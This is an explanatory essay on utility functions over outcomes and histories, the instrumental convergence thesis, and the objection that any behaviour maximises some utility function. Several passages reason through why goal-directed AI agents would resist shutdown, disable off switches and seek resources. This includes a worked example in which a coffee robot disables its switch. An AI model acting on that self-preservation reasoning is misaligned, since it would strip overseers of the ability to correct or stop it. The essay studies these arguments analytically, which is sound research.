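# Utility functions over action histories and the claim that any behaviour maximises some utility

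## Utility functions, histories and the claim that most goals favour power

A utility function assigns a number to each thing that might happen, with higher numbers for the things an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe choice in general, and researchers who study advanced AI use them to describe the goals of artificial agents. Some of these researchers argue that most goals would give a capable agent reason to avoid shutdown, gather resources and gain power. How widely that argument applies depends on whether the utility function scores the state in which the world ends up or the whole record of what the agent did and saw on the way there.

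### Agents, histories and expected utility

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, and its environment is everything outside it that its actions may affect. For example, the agent could be a robot fetching coffee. At each step, the robot performs one action from a fixed list (roll forward, turn, order, go home) and then receives one observation, an image from its camera. The environment determines the next image, or the probability of each possible image, given everything that has happened so far.

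The robot's observation history is the complete sequence of images it receives during the errand. Its action-observation history also includes its actions, in order: go to the near café, see an open sign, order, see a full cup. A policy is a rule that assigns a next action to every possible history so far, including histories that never occur. The robot's policy therefore covers what it would do in front of a locked door, even if the door is open that day.

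Now suppose that the near café serves good coffee but opens on only 60% of afternoons, while the far café always opens and serves mediocre coffee. The robot has time for one trip. Its utility function gives 1 to good coffee, 0.5 to mediocre coffee and 0 to no coffee. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. Going to the near café has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and going to the far café has 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility goes to the near one. If mediocre coffee were worth 0.7, it would go to the far one. In general, for a policy π,

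EU(π) = Σ P(x | π) · u(x),

where the sum runs over every x that the utility function u scores, and P(x | π) is the probability of x if the agent follows π. Nothing in the formula fixes what x is. In the example it is the quality of the coffee, but it could as well be a full record of the afternoon.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The numbers in the example look arbitrary. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how an agent's preferences can pin such numbers down. Their theorem concerns a set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, a lottery being any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. In the version that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the preferences have to meet four conditions:

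- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent faces each of them mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

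An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function over outcomes.

The continuity condition also gives us a way to measure utility. Suppose the robot is indifferent between mediocre coffee and a gamble with a 75% chance of good coffee and a 25% chance of no coffee. If no coffee has utility 0 and good coffee has utility 1, then mediocre coffee must have utility 0.75. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If no coffee has utility 1 and good coffee has utility 5, then mediocre coffee has utility 4, and the robot makes the same choices.

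The theorem takes an agent's preferences as given, and the utility function summarises them. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions behaves as if it maximised expected utility, but it need not store a utility function or calculate with one.

The theorem also takes the set of outcomes as given. An outcome might be "coffee on the desk", "coffee on the desk after a patient wait in the queue", or a full record of the afternoon, and the proof is the same in each case. Philosophers call the choice of which differences make two outcomes distinct the individuation of outcomes. One good reason to distinguish outcomes finely is that some people care about how a result came about as well as what it is, and a model of their preferences should include whatever matters to them. If someone objects to lying, for example, a modeller can add "and I lied to get it" to the description of every outcome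 that a lie would produce. But choices that look inconsistent under one description can become consistent under a finer one, and if every such redescription is allowed, the theory no longer rules anything out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem under the heading of rational desire.

### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early statement of the claim that most goals favour power in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

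The argument starts from systems that already have goals. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Omohundro then used a coherence argument to get from goals to utility functions. Coherence arguments aim to show that an agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximiser does worse by its own standards. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller will drive in circles, using up time and energy but ending each lap no better off by their own ranking, and a trader who notices the cycle can charge them for every lap. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite itself would find and remove such weaknesses, where doing so did not take too many resources, until it behaved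 like the rational agent of economic theory.

Omohundro's standard example of how the drives follow is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so any action that allows a shutdown scores very badly by its own goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) applies the same reasoning to the other drives. The robot should try to get more resources, more copies of itself or better algorithms if they mean better chess or more of it, and it should resist a change of goal if that means less chess.

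The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual definition and its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom first argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about paperclips or the digits of pi. On that view, we can infer little about a machine's final goals from its intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis gives us another way to predict its behaviour. Some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list of such goals, which resembles Omohundro's,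 consists of self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the point about self-preservation more briefly, in a line that Tarsney (2025) borrows in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose that on one trip in ten, a passer-by switches off the robot from the earlier example before it reaches the café. The expected utility of going to the near café drops from 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the robot can disable its off switch without losing any utility, doing so first restores the expected utility to 0.6, and an expected-utility maximiser will choose that policy. The utility function scores only coffee, not survival or switches, and the same calculation would work for tea or a parcel.

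The calculation also shows why the thesis concerns a tendency. If disabling the switch took so long that the near café's chance of being open fell to 50%, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone and accept the risk (0.54 against 0.5). Bostrom attaches several such conditions. The argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. An agent with poor technology may use up more in acquiring extra resources than it gains from them, and one that arrives after its competitors have taken everything may have nothing left to acquire. Bostrom is also more guarded than Omohundro about coherence. To the related argument that incoherent beliefs expose an agent to losing bets, Bostrom replies that an agent has little to lose if it expects to meet no clever bookmaker or refuses to bet. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests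 an inner urge like those people feel. An agent can pursue something without such an urge, as most people do when they file a tax return to avoid trouble.

The thesis can apply even to goals that look modest. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to keep checking the count, as long as each check made it slightly more confident that it had made 32 and it had no better use for those resources.

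Both authors allow for exceptions. Omohundro mentions "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, and sets them aside as irrelevant to most real systems. He may well be right about the systems people would choose to build, but that is a judgment about designers, and no theorem about utility functions supports it. It is far from obvious that perverse goals are rare among all mathematically possible utility functions.

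Omohundro and Bostrom rarely used the word "power" explicitly. Later writers made it central because most items on the two lists look like ways of having more of it. Being destroyed removes an agent's ability to advance its goals, while resources, information and better reasoning add to that ability. Later writers also tried to define "most goals" precisely. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave the first formal theory of the subject. It used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and proved that certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. Tarsney interprets "most goals" using a utility function drawn at random by someone with no information about which outcomes the agent favours. Such a person should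 use a symmetric prior, a probability distribution over utility functions that stays the same when outcomes are swapped. A goal is then convergent, roughly, if a randomly drawn utility function is more likely than not to favour it.

Not everyone accepts that an agent will seek power just because power would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the weaker claim that power would serve many goals from the stronger claim that many agents will pursue it. Even the weaker claim involves counting goals, which requires first deciding what a goal can be about.

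### Three things a utility function can score

The simplest option is to score only the final state of the world. Such an outcome utility might give the robot 1 if there is coffee on the desk at five o'clock and 0 otherwise. Two afternoons that end in the same way get the same value, whatever happened in between. Most of the familiar examples fit this pattern, including the paperclips. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) similarly defines a trained neural network's goals as the favoured outcomes towards which it consistently plans.

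A utility function may instead score observation histories. It could then score an afternoon higher if the camera never shows a closed sign, or if the coffee appears early. The robot's actions still affect the score only through what the camera records.

The most permissive option is a history utility, which can assign any value to any action-observation history. It can reward the robot for joining the back of the queue, even if pushing in would have produced the same images. It can also reward the robot for turning left at every third junction, or for spinning on the spot until its battery runs out. The class includes both sensible rules of conduct and pointless ones, and there is no mathematical distinction between them.

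The three options differ greatly in how much freedom they leave. Suppose the robot has two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, and the errand lasts ten steps. A utility function that depends only on the last observation has 2 values to set. One over observation histories has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and one over action-observation histories has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, and each value can be anything. The larger classes contain the smaller ones. A utility function over observation histories is one over action-observation histories that ignores the actions. If the last observation reveals the final state, a utility function over outcomes is one over histories that ignores everything before the end.

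Much of the debate about instrumental convergence depends on which of these classes a "random goal" is drawn from. The coffee argument relied on a utility function that depended on the result of the trip. If the robot can have any utility function over histories, then every possible policy, including one that leads straight to shutdown, maximises some utility function. Under certain assumptions about the environment, random goals of this kind do not favour survival or power overall.

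Critics have used this to raise what may be called the triviality objection. If utility functions can be defined over histories, the statement that an agent "maximises some utility function" rules out no behaviour, so nothing follows from it about what the agent will do. It remains to ask whether the objection is correct and, if so, whether it defeats the thesis of instrumental convergence or only one way of arguing for it.

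## Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

The mathematical part of the triviality objection is correct and has a short proof. For any deterministic policy, meaning one that specifies exactly one action after each possible history, there is a utility function over histories that the policy maximises.

### The construction

Suppose an agent acts for T steps. We can write a complete action-observation history h as a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on up to step T. For a deterministic policy π, define a utility function u_π:

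- u_π(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, given the part of h that comes before it;
- u_π(h) = 0 if any action in h differs from what π prescribes.

On the coffee robot's ten-step errand, the camera can produce 1,024 different sequences of images, and each sequence occurs in exactly one history in which the robot follows π at every step. So u_π assigns a utility of 1 to those 1,024 histories and 0 to all others.

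A robot that follows π takes the prescribed action at every step, whatever its camera shows. Every history it can produce therefore has utility 1, so π has expected utility 1. No history has utility greater than 1, so π maximises expected utility.

A policy that departs from π with probability d at some point during the errand has expected utility 1 − d, so it does worse than π whenever d is above zero. Another policy ties with π only if every difference between them comes after a history that never occurs. For example, the two might act differently at a locked door, on a route where no door is ever locked.

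This proof does not use the environment's probabilities, so π maximises u_π in every environment. It also does not require π to be good at anything, so it applies to a policy that plays excellent chess, one that drives into a wall, and one that immediately presses the off switch.

### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) brought the construction to the attention of many AI safety researchers. In the debate that followed, the standard example was a robot that does nothing but twitch. Its policy is to twitch after every history, so u_π assigns 1 to any history in which the robot only twitches and 0 to any other. By the proof above, the robot maximises expected utility.

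In a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez warns against reading this as a description of a robot that wants to twitch, because the robot does not maximise the probability of its own twitching. Shah likewise explained that he began with a machine that twitches and only afterwards found that a utility function fitted it.

Suppose a robot has ten steps in all and must spend one step charging after every three twitches, or else it stops for good. The robot that merely twitches makes three twitches and stops. A robot whose utility is the number of twitches it makes will charge twice and twitch eight times. If someone reaches for the off switch, the merely twitching robot goes on twitching, because doing anything to prevent the shutdown would depart from its policy and reduce the value of the whole history to 0. The robot that maximises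 its twitches has the same reason to disable the switch as the robot that fetches coffee.

The example also shows why u_π must stay at 0 after any deviation, even if the agent follows π from then on. Shah's version of the construction instead scores each step separately, giving 1 if the action is the one the policy would take and 0 if not, and adds up the scores. That works if the agent runs for the same number of steps whatever it does, or runs for ever. But our robot can stop early. Under Shah's scoring, it earns 3 points if it only twitches and 8 if it also spends two steps charging, because those steps score 0 but let it twitch for longer. The robot that only twitches therefore does not maximise the sum. When a reader raised this problem, Shah agreed and said that he had been assuming an agent with no final step.

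### Policies that randomise

The robot might instead use a random number generator to twitch left or right with equal probability at each step. The construction does not apply directly, because this policy does not prescribe a single action.

We can think of a randomising agent as one that tosses all its coins in advance and then follows whichever deterministic policy comes up. Its expected utility is the average of those policies' expected utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This average is less than the largest of them unless they are all equal. So a randomising agent can be optimal only if every deterministic policy it might follow is optimal too.

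A utility function that assigns 1 to every history of left and right twitches, in any order, makes the coin-tossing robot optimal. It also makes a robot that always twitches left optimal, as well as one that twitches left 90% of the time. No utility function over histories makes even odds strictly better than all the alternatives. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no reward of the kind they study makes choosing at random the only optimal way to play rock-paper-scissors.

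This exception is narrower than it seems because most software random number generators are deterministic programs that start from a seed. Once we fix the seed, the robot has a deterministic policy and the original construction applies.

### Earlier versions

Shah thought he had seen the idea before. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) had given essentially the function u_π, which assigns utility 1 to a history if each action in it is what the agent would have done, and 0 otherwise. Dewey had argued that agents built to maximise a reward signal share a characteristic pattern of behaviour. The construction showed that agents that maximise a utility function over their whole history share no such pattern, because every agent belongs to that class.

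In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used the idea to support their proposal to train AI systems with a reward function learned from human feedback. They wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists in principle. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends, and suppose the agent is rewarded every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. If the agent can stay within H, every optimal policy does so. A history that contains one bad act stays outside H whatever the agent does next, so this version does not have the problem with early stopping. Leike and colleagues call the example trivial and go on to ask whether a reward model could represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly in new situations.

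Dewey took the construction as a reason to expect utility maximisers to have no behaviour in common, and Leike and colleagues took it as a reason to think that good behaviour can at least be expressed. Both were right, because the construction works equally well for every policy. One reader of Shah's post had long called it the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. There might be a principled way to exclude such functions, and the usual proposals appeal to simplicity.

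### What expected utility still rules out

Shah argues that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has content even if every policy maximises some utility function, because most of its conditions concern lotteries, whereas his construction covers only what an agent does in a world without chance. In such a world the conditions require little more than transitive preferences. An observer who sees the agent produce one history can always put that history at the top of a transitive ranking.

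The proof above goes a little further than Shah's reply because it allows for chance, but it concerns only which policy ranks highest. An agent may also have preferences among lotteries it never gets to choose between, and these can conflict with every utility function over histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two scores, which we can call profit and safety. The agent must keep its average safety at zero or above, and among the options that do, it prefers the one with the highest average profit.

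- A is a coin toss between a history with profit 1 and safety −1 and a history with profit 0 and safety 1. On average it has profit 0.5 and safety 0.
- B is a history with profit 1 and safety −1 for certain.

The agent prefers A because B breaks the safety condition. Mixing each option half and half with C, a history with profit 0 and safety 1, reverses this preference. The mixture with A has average profit 0.25 and safety 0.5, while the mixture with B has average profit 0.5 and safety 0. Both meet the safety condition, so the agent prefers the mixture with B for its higher profit. This reversal violates the independence condition, because both mixtures contain C in the same proportion. No utility function over histories can therefore reproduce the agent's ranking. But if the agent settles on a deterministic policy, that policy maximises its own u_π.

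So the theorem does constrain an agent's preferences, but someone who watches the agent follow a deterministic policy will never see it break the constraint.

### Rewards that depend on the current state

The construction needs a utility function that can depend on the whole history. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to maximise the sum, usually with later rewards counting for less. The reward is normally Markov, meaning it depends on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on how the agent got there.

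Some of the triviality remains under this restriction. A stationary policy is one whose action depends only on the current state. Any such policy is optimal if the agent gets reward 1 for taking the action the policy prescribes in its current state, and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate note that expressing a task is therefore "rather trivial" if a task is just a stationary deterministic policy that should be optimal.

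But plenty of behaviour is not stationary. Suppose the coffee robot turns left on its first visit to a junction and right on its second, and the state records only where the robot is. Any Markov reward has an optimal stationary policy, so the alternating robot can at best tie with a robot that turns the same way every time. A utility function over histories can rank alternating strictly higher.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one version, a designer names a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must make all of them equally good and every other policy worse. No Markov reward can do this for the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. Their smallest interesting example has two states, left and right, and two actions, and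 the designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state. The two acceptable policies are to take action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the unacceptable policy of taking action 1 in both states is optimal too. A Markov reward cannot make the right choice in one state depend on the choice in another, but a history utility can do so by giving 1 to the records in which the two choices differ.

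Such failures also occur when the sets of acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked how many of the sets a Markov reward could express. The share was below 100% in nearly every case, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less similar. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

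In their other small example, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can favour one over the other. History utilities have the same limit, as in the case of the locked door.

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which extra assumptions the Markov restriction requires. They study Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions are enough to make the hypothesis true. The reward for each step is the change that step makes to the utility of the history, and these changes add up to the utility of the whole history.

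For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must also meet a fifth condition, which amounts to this equation:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Here t is a single step, h is whatever comes after it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same step before two different continuations can shrink the difference in value between them, but it cannot reverse which is better. The two-state task breaks this condition because the designer prefers action 2 on the right after action 1 on the left, but prefers action 1 on the right after action 2 on the left.

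Markov rewards also cannot express some attitudes to risk. Suppose we prefer an agent that reliably collects 5 units of reward to one that collects 11 units half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second has a higher average of 5.5. The square root of total reward is a utility function over histories that gives this preference, since it averages about 2.24 for the reliable agent and 1.66 for the other. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards cannot in general rank policies by a curved function of total reward.

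Whether Markov rewards avoid the triviality objection depends on what the state includes. In the task with two states, a Markov reward could express the task if the state recorded the agent's previous action as well as its location. If the state recorded everything the agent had done and seen, a Markov reward could express any deterministic policy. The claim that an agent maximises some Markov reward therefore excludes less behaviour when the state includes more of the past. Choosing what the state includes is the reinforcement learning version of choosing how to individuate outcomes.

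### The pizza trades

The main coherence argument in the debate with Shah resembles Omohundro's story of the traveller who drives in circles. The argument comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, retells it in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*.

A customer with an onion pizza pays one cent to swap it for a pineapple pizza, another cent to swap the pineapple for mushroom, and a third to swap the mushroom for onion again. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the cycle can repeat for ever. After a hundred trades the customer is a dollar poorer and has a pizza they already had near the start. No utility function over pizzas fits these choices, because utility would have to rise with every trade and yet be the same each time the customer returned to the same pizza.

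Byrnes points out that the story assumes the customer cares about which pizza they end up with. Perhaps they don't care about pizza but enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen and back. Suppose each trip is worth 2 points to them and each cent they spend takes away 1 point. Then every trade leaves them a point better off. The customer makes the same trades as before, but now they are paying for entertainment. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the more everyday example of a round trip to Paris. The traveller pays to leave home, pays again to come back and ends up where they started with less money, but nobody thinks they have been exploited.

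We could test which kind of customer we are dealing with by offering to have the waiter run to the kitchen and bring back the same pizza for a cent. A customer who enjoys the running will pay, and one with circular tastes in pizza will not. Tests like this can rule out particular explanations, which is usually all we need in ordinary life. But they cannot show that the customer maximises no utility function, because we can always write down a u_π that also fits their answers to the tests.

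So we can conclude from the trades that the customer is making a mistake only if we add a premise about what the customer cares about. We can supply that premise from experience for people in restaurants, but we would have to argue for it in the case of an unfamiliar kind of agent.

### What this does to coherence arguments

Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that an agent whose choices are incoherent loses out by its own standards, and that strong enough optimisation will remove any such losses that are easy to find. He counts any loss that humans can foresee as easy to find. He therefore concludes that we should not expect to predict any incoherence in a very capable agent, and should model it as a maximiser of expected utility.

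Shah does not dispute these steps. He objects to the further inference that a very capable agent will pursue goals in the world and so will have the usual reasons to resist shutdown. The twitching robot maximises expected utility but has no such goals and no such reasons. The inference requires the extra premise that the agent's utility function is mostly about outcomes, which does not follow from coherence.

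Shah distinguishes two arguments for expecting AI systems with goals. One infers that an agent has goals from the fact that it is intelligent, and the other predicts that people will choose to build agents with goals. His post attacks only the first. In later comments he said that he thought people were likely to build such agents, and that his post showed only that arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than theorems, not that they are wrong. He also accepted that the coherence argument works if we assume from the start that the agent cares about fairly simple things.

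Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, agreed with Shah's central point but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed otherwise. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky starts with an agent that has goals and concludes that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. Shah's construction does not contradict that claim. Kosoy added that the claim is of little use on its own, since expected utility constrains nothing until we say more about the utility function, and suggested that theorists look for assumptions better suited to studying goals.

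On this reading, Yudkowsky's argument is sound but conditional. We can use it to predict how an agent with goals about outcomes will behave, but we need other grounds for believing that the agent has such goals. It may well have them. Byrnes himself expects powerful AI systems to care about the distant future, and when he and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, they argued mainly about how training might produce such goals.

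### Whether there are coherence theorems at all

Elliott Thornley raised a separate objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Shah grants that incoherent agents lose out and asks what follows, but Thornley denies that anyone has proved that they lose out. People often cite theorems as showing that if an agent doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser, it is liable to choose a strategy when another available strategy is better by the agent's own standards. Thornley says that no such theorem exists.

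The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem contains no statement about what happens to agents that violate its conditions. The same is true of a later theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violations harm the agent, but they depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, and those assumptions may be false.

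Thornley mainly disputes completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent has a good coffee and cannot rank it against a book. It cannot rank the book against a slightly worse coffee either, although it prefers the good coffee to the worse one. A trader offers the book for the good coffee, and then the worse coffee for the book. If the agent accepts both trades, it has exchanged a good coffee for a worse one. The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the good coffee, it refuses the worse one and keeps the book. It still cannot rank coffee against books, but it does not end up with an option it considers worse than the one it started with.

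Defenders of money-pump arguments answer that a rational agent should consider only the options it still has. By the time of the second trade the good coffee is gone, so it should not affect the choice. Thornley replies that this is a claim about ideal rationality, while the question is how advanced artificial agents will actually behave. An agent needs only a little memory to keep track of what it has turned down, and the rule never makes it choose against its own preferences. So avoiding exploitation does not seem to require complete preferences.

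Thornley asks for a theorem about agents that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility. If any utility function over histories counts as a representation, no deterministic agent fits that description, because each one maximises its own u_π. A theorem about such deterministic agents would be true only because none exist. A coherence theorem can therefore have content only if it limits what the utility function can assign value to.

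*A simple toy coherence theorem* does this by assigning value only to the state of the world at a fixed final time, in an environment without chance. Under that restriction, some behaviour is inconsistent. Suppose the coffee robot is one step from the end of its errand, and can reach either the near café or the far one from either of two streets. If its policy is to go to the near café from one street and the far café from the other, both choices are optimal only if the two cafés have equal value. The theorem also has to exclude utility functions that give every final state the same value, since those would make every policy optimal again.

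## When a stated goal says more than the behaviour it explains

If we know that the coffee robot wants coffee on the desk by five o'clock, we can predict things we have never seen it do. It will probably try the far café when the near one is shut, and look for the stairs when the lift breaks down. We could also describe the robot as maximising u_π, the function that gives 1 to every history in which the robot follows its own policy π. But we can't predict anything from this until we know π, and then we no longer need the function. Philosophers and AI researchers have looked for a test that accepts the coffee goal and rejects u_π. They have tried limiting the differences an agent may care about, limiting the part of the world that the utility function scores, requiring a short description, and measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour.

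### Differences worth caring about

Philosophers met the problem in ordinary choices. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be on a mountain. His preferences go round in a circle, which violates transitivity. The circle disappears if we split "home" into two outcomes:

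home (having refused Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (having refused the mountains).

That seems fair to Maurice, but the same repair can be applied to anyone's preferences. Filipović's other character, Herb, wants only the highest return on his money. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences are transitive too. A theory that permits every such split rules out no preferences. The function u_π can split outcomes even more finely, by treating every history as a separate outcome.

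Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also offers a version that allows any distinction between outcomes but requires the agent to be indifferent between those that do not differ in such a way. Maurice passes on either version if refusing the mountains is cowardly, because cowardice makes an evening at home worse. Herb fails because the name of the other share on offer does not affect his return.

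It is hard to decide which differences justify treating two outcomes as distinct. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having turned down a trip to real ones. If feeling silly justifies the split, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat when a Volkswagen is available does not. If it doesn't, we need to explain why feeling silly doesn't make the evening worse. The answer depends on whether the value of the outcome has changed, which in turn depends on whether Maurice may rationally distinguish the two outcomes. Filipović would rather give up the finer descriptions and accept that transitivity binds agents only in some domains.

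Broome's rule has a further weakness when applied to artificial agents. It classes a robot that cares about turning left at every third junction as irrational, but it gives no reason to think such a robot could not be built. If Bostrom is right that intelligence puts almost no limit on final goals, a machine could plan very well and still have preferences the rule forbids. The rule restores content to the claim that *rational* agents maximise utility, but we could not use it to predict what a particular machine will do.

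James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) tries to distinguish rational from irrational preferences without telling anyone what to care about. In Dreier's test, as presented in Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), Maurice imagines staying at home without the cowardice, as he would if Rome were the alternative, and compares that with mountaineering. The repaired ranking puts this way of staying at home first. If Maurice agrees, he does distinguish the two ways of staying at home. If he had just never noticed that his preferences were circular, or does not care which option he turned down, his preferences are irrational.

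No one can ever offer Maurice this choice, because anyone who offers him home or the mountains has made the mountains the alternative. The test therefore depends on an attitude that none of his choices could reveal, and Dreier accepts that nobody could show intransitive preferences through behaviour alone. Mamou adds that one question is not enough. His Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but her reason is that going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Asking her about staying at home would reveal nothing unusual, so an examiner would have to ask about every option paired with every alternative.

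The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued in 1993 that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or social norms. Suppose a dinner guest takes a large apple rather than an orange, an orange rather than a small apple, and a small apple rather than a large one. These choices look inconsistent until we learn that the guest took the small apple to leave the large one for the host. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices and is distinct from them. On that view, whether the robot has a given goal depends partly on what goes on inside it, and a complete log of its movements might not settle the question.

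Moral philosophers have had a parallel argument about consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts only by how good their consequences are. If an act's consequences can include the fact that someone broke a promise, a rule against breaking promises becomes a view about consequences. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea (2025) describes someone who walks out of a discussion and slams the door only if they believe their friend would have started shouting had they stayed. This person counts as a consequentialist if consequences include what the friend would have done, but not if they include only what actually happened.

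Campbell Brown's "Consequentialize This" (2011) replies that some moral theories resist this treatment once consequentialism has a precise definition. One of Brown's conditions is that the ranking of outcomes must be the same for everyone. Suppose a theory forbids Alice to lie even to prevent a lie by Bob, and forbids Bob to lie even to prevent one by Alice. The ranking must put "only Bob lies" above "only Alice lies" to give the right verdict for Alice, and the reverse to give the right verdict for Bob, so no shared ranking can give both. This is a good reply in ethics, but it does not help with u_π, because nobody expects different agents to share a utility function.

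### Goals about the end of the errand

A simpler remedy is to specify in advance what the utility function may score. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI safety researchers, do this in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). The example of the robot choosing between two cafés from two streets showed the final step of their argument, and the full theorem covers errands of any length.

Let v(s) be the value of ending in state s, and suppose that nothing before the end counts. The best result the robot can still achieve from state s at time t is then

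V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1),

where the maximum runs over every state s′ that the robot can reach in one step, and V equals v at the final time. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.

Now suppose the robot can reach both the north square and the south square from each of two streets, and it walks north from one street and south from the other. As with the two cafés, both choices can be optimal only if V(north) equals V(south). Suppose also that the robot would go on from the north square to the bakery and from the south square to the library. An optimal policy gets the best result available, so V(north) is the value of ending at the bakery and V(south) is the value of ending at the library. The bakery and the library must therefore have the same value.

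Each reversal of this kind adds an equation between the utilities of final states. If the equations link all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state is equally good. If they leave two or more separate groups, we can rank the groups by which ones the policy chooses over others, and the policy is optimal for that ranking. So the policies that maximise only constant utilities over final states are exactly those whose reversals link all the final states.

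Wentworth and Lorell's example is a policy that always stays where it is, in a world where every state is reachable from every other. If a robot following this policy stays in the kitchen when it could go to the hall, its utility function must value the kitchen at least as highly as the hall. Because it would also stay in the hall when it could go to the kitchen, the two must have equal value. The same is true of every pair of rooms, so the robot, which is much like the one that only twitches, does not maximise any utility function that values some rooms above others.

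The theorem can exclude very few policies. Suppose a robot has one move left and can reach any of three rooms, including the one it is in. A policy names a next room for each current room, so there are 3³ = 27 policies. For a policy to be optimal, every room it picks must be among the best, because the robot could have gone to any other. A policy that picks all three rooms, each from a different starting room, therefore fits only uniform values. Six policies do this, including the one that always stays put, and the other 21 fit some non-uniform values. With ten rooms, the theorem excludes only about one policy in 2,800. If we also assume that the robot never values two rooms equally, only 3 of the 27 three-room policies remain, those that head for the same room from everywhere. In this example, how much the theorem excludes depends mostly on how many differences between endings we assume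 the robot cares about.

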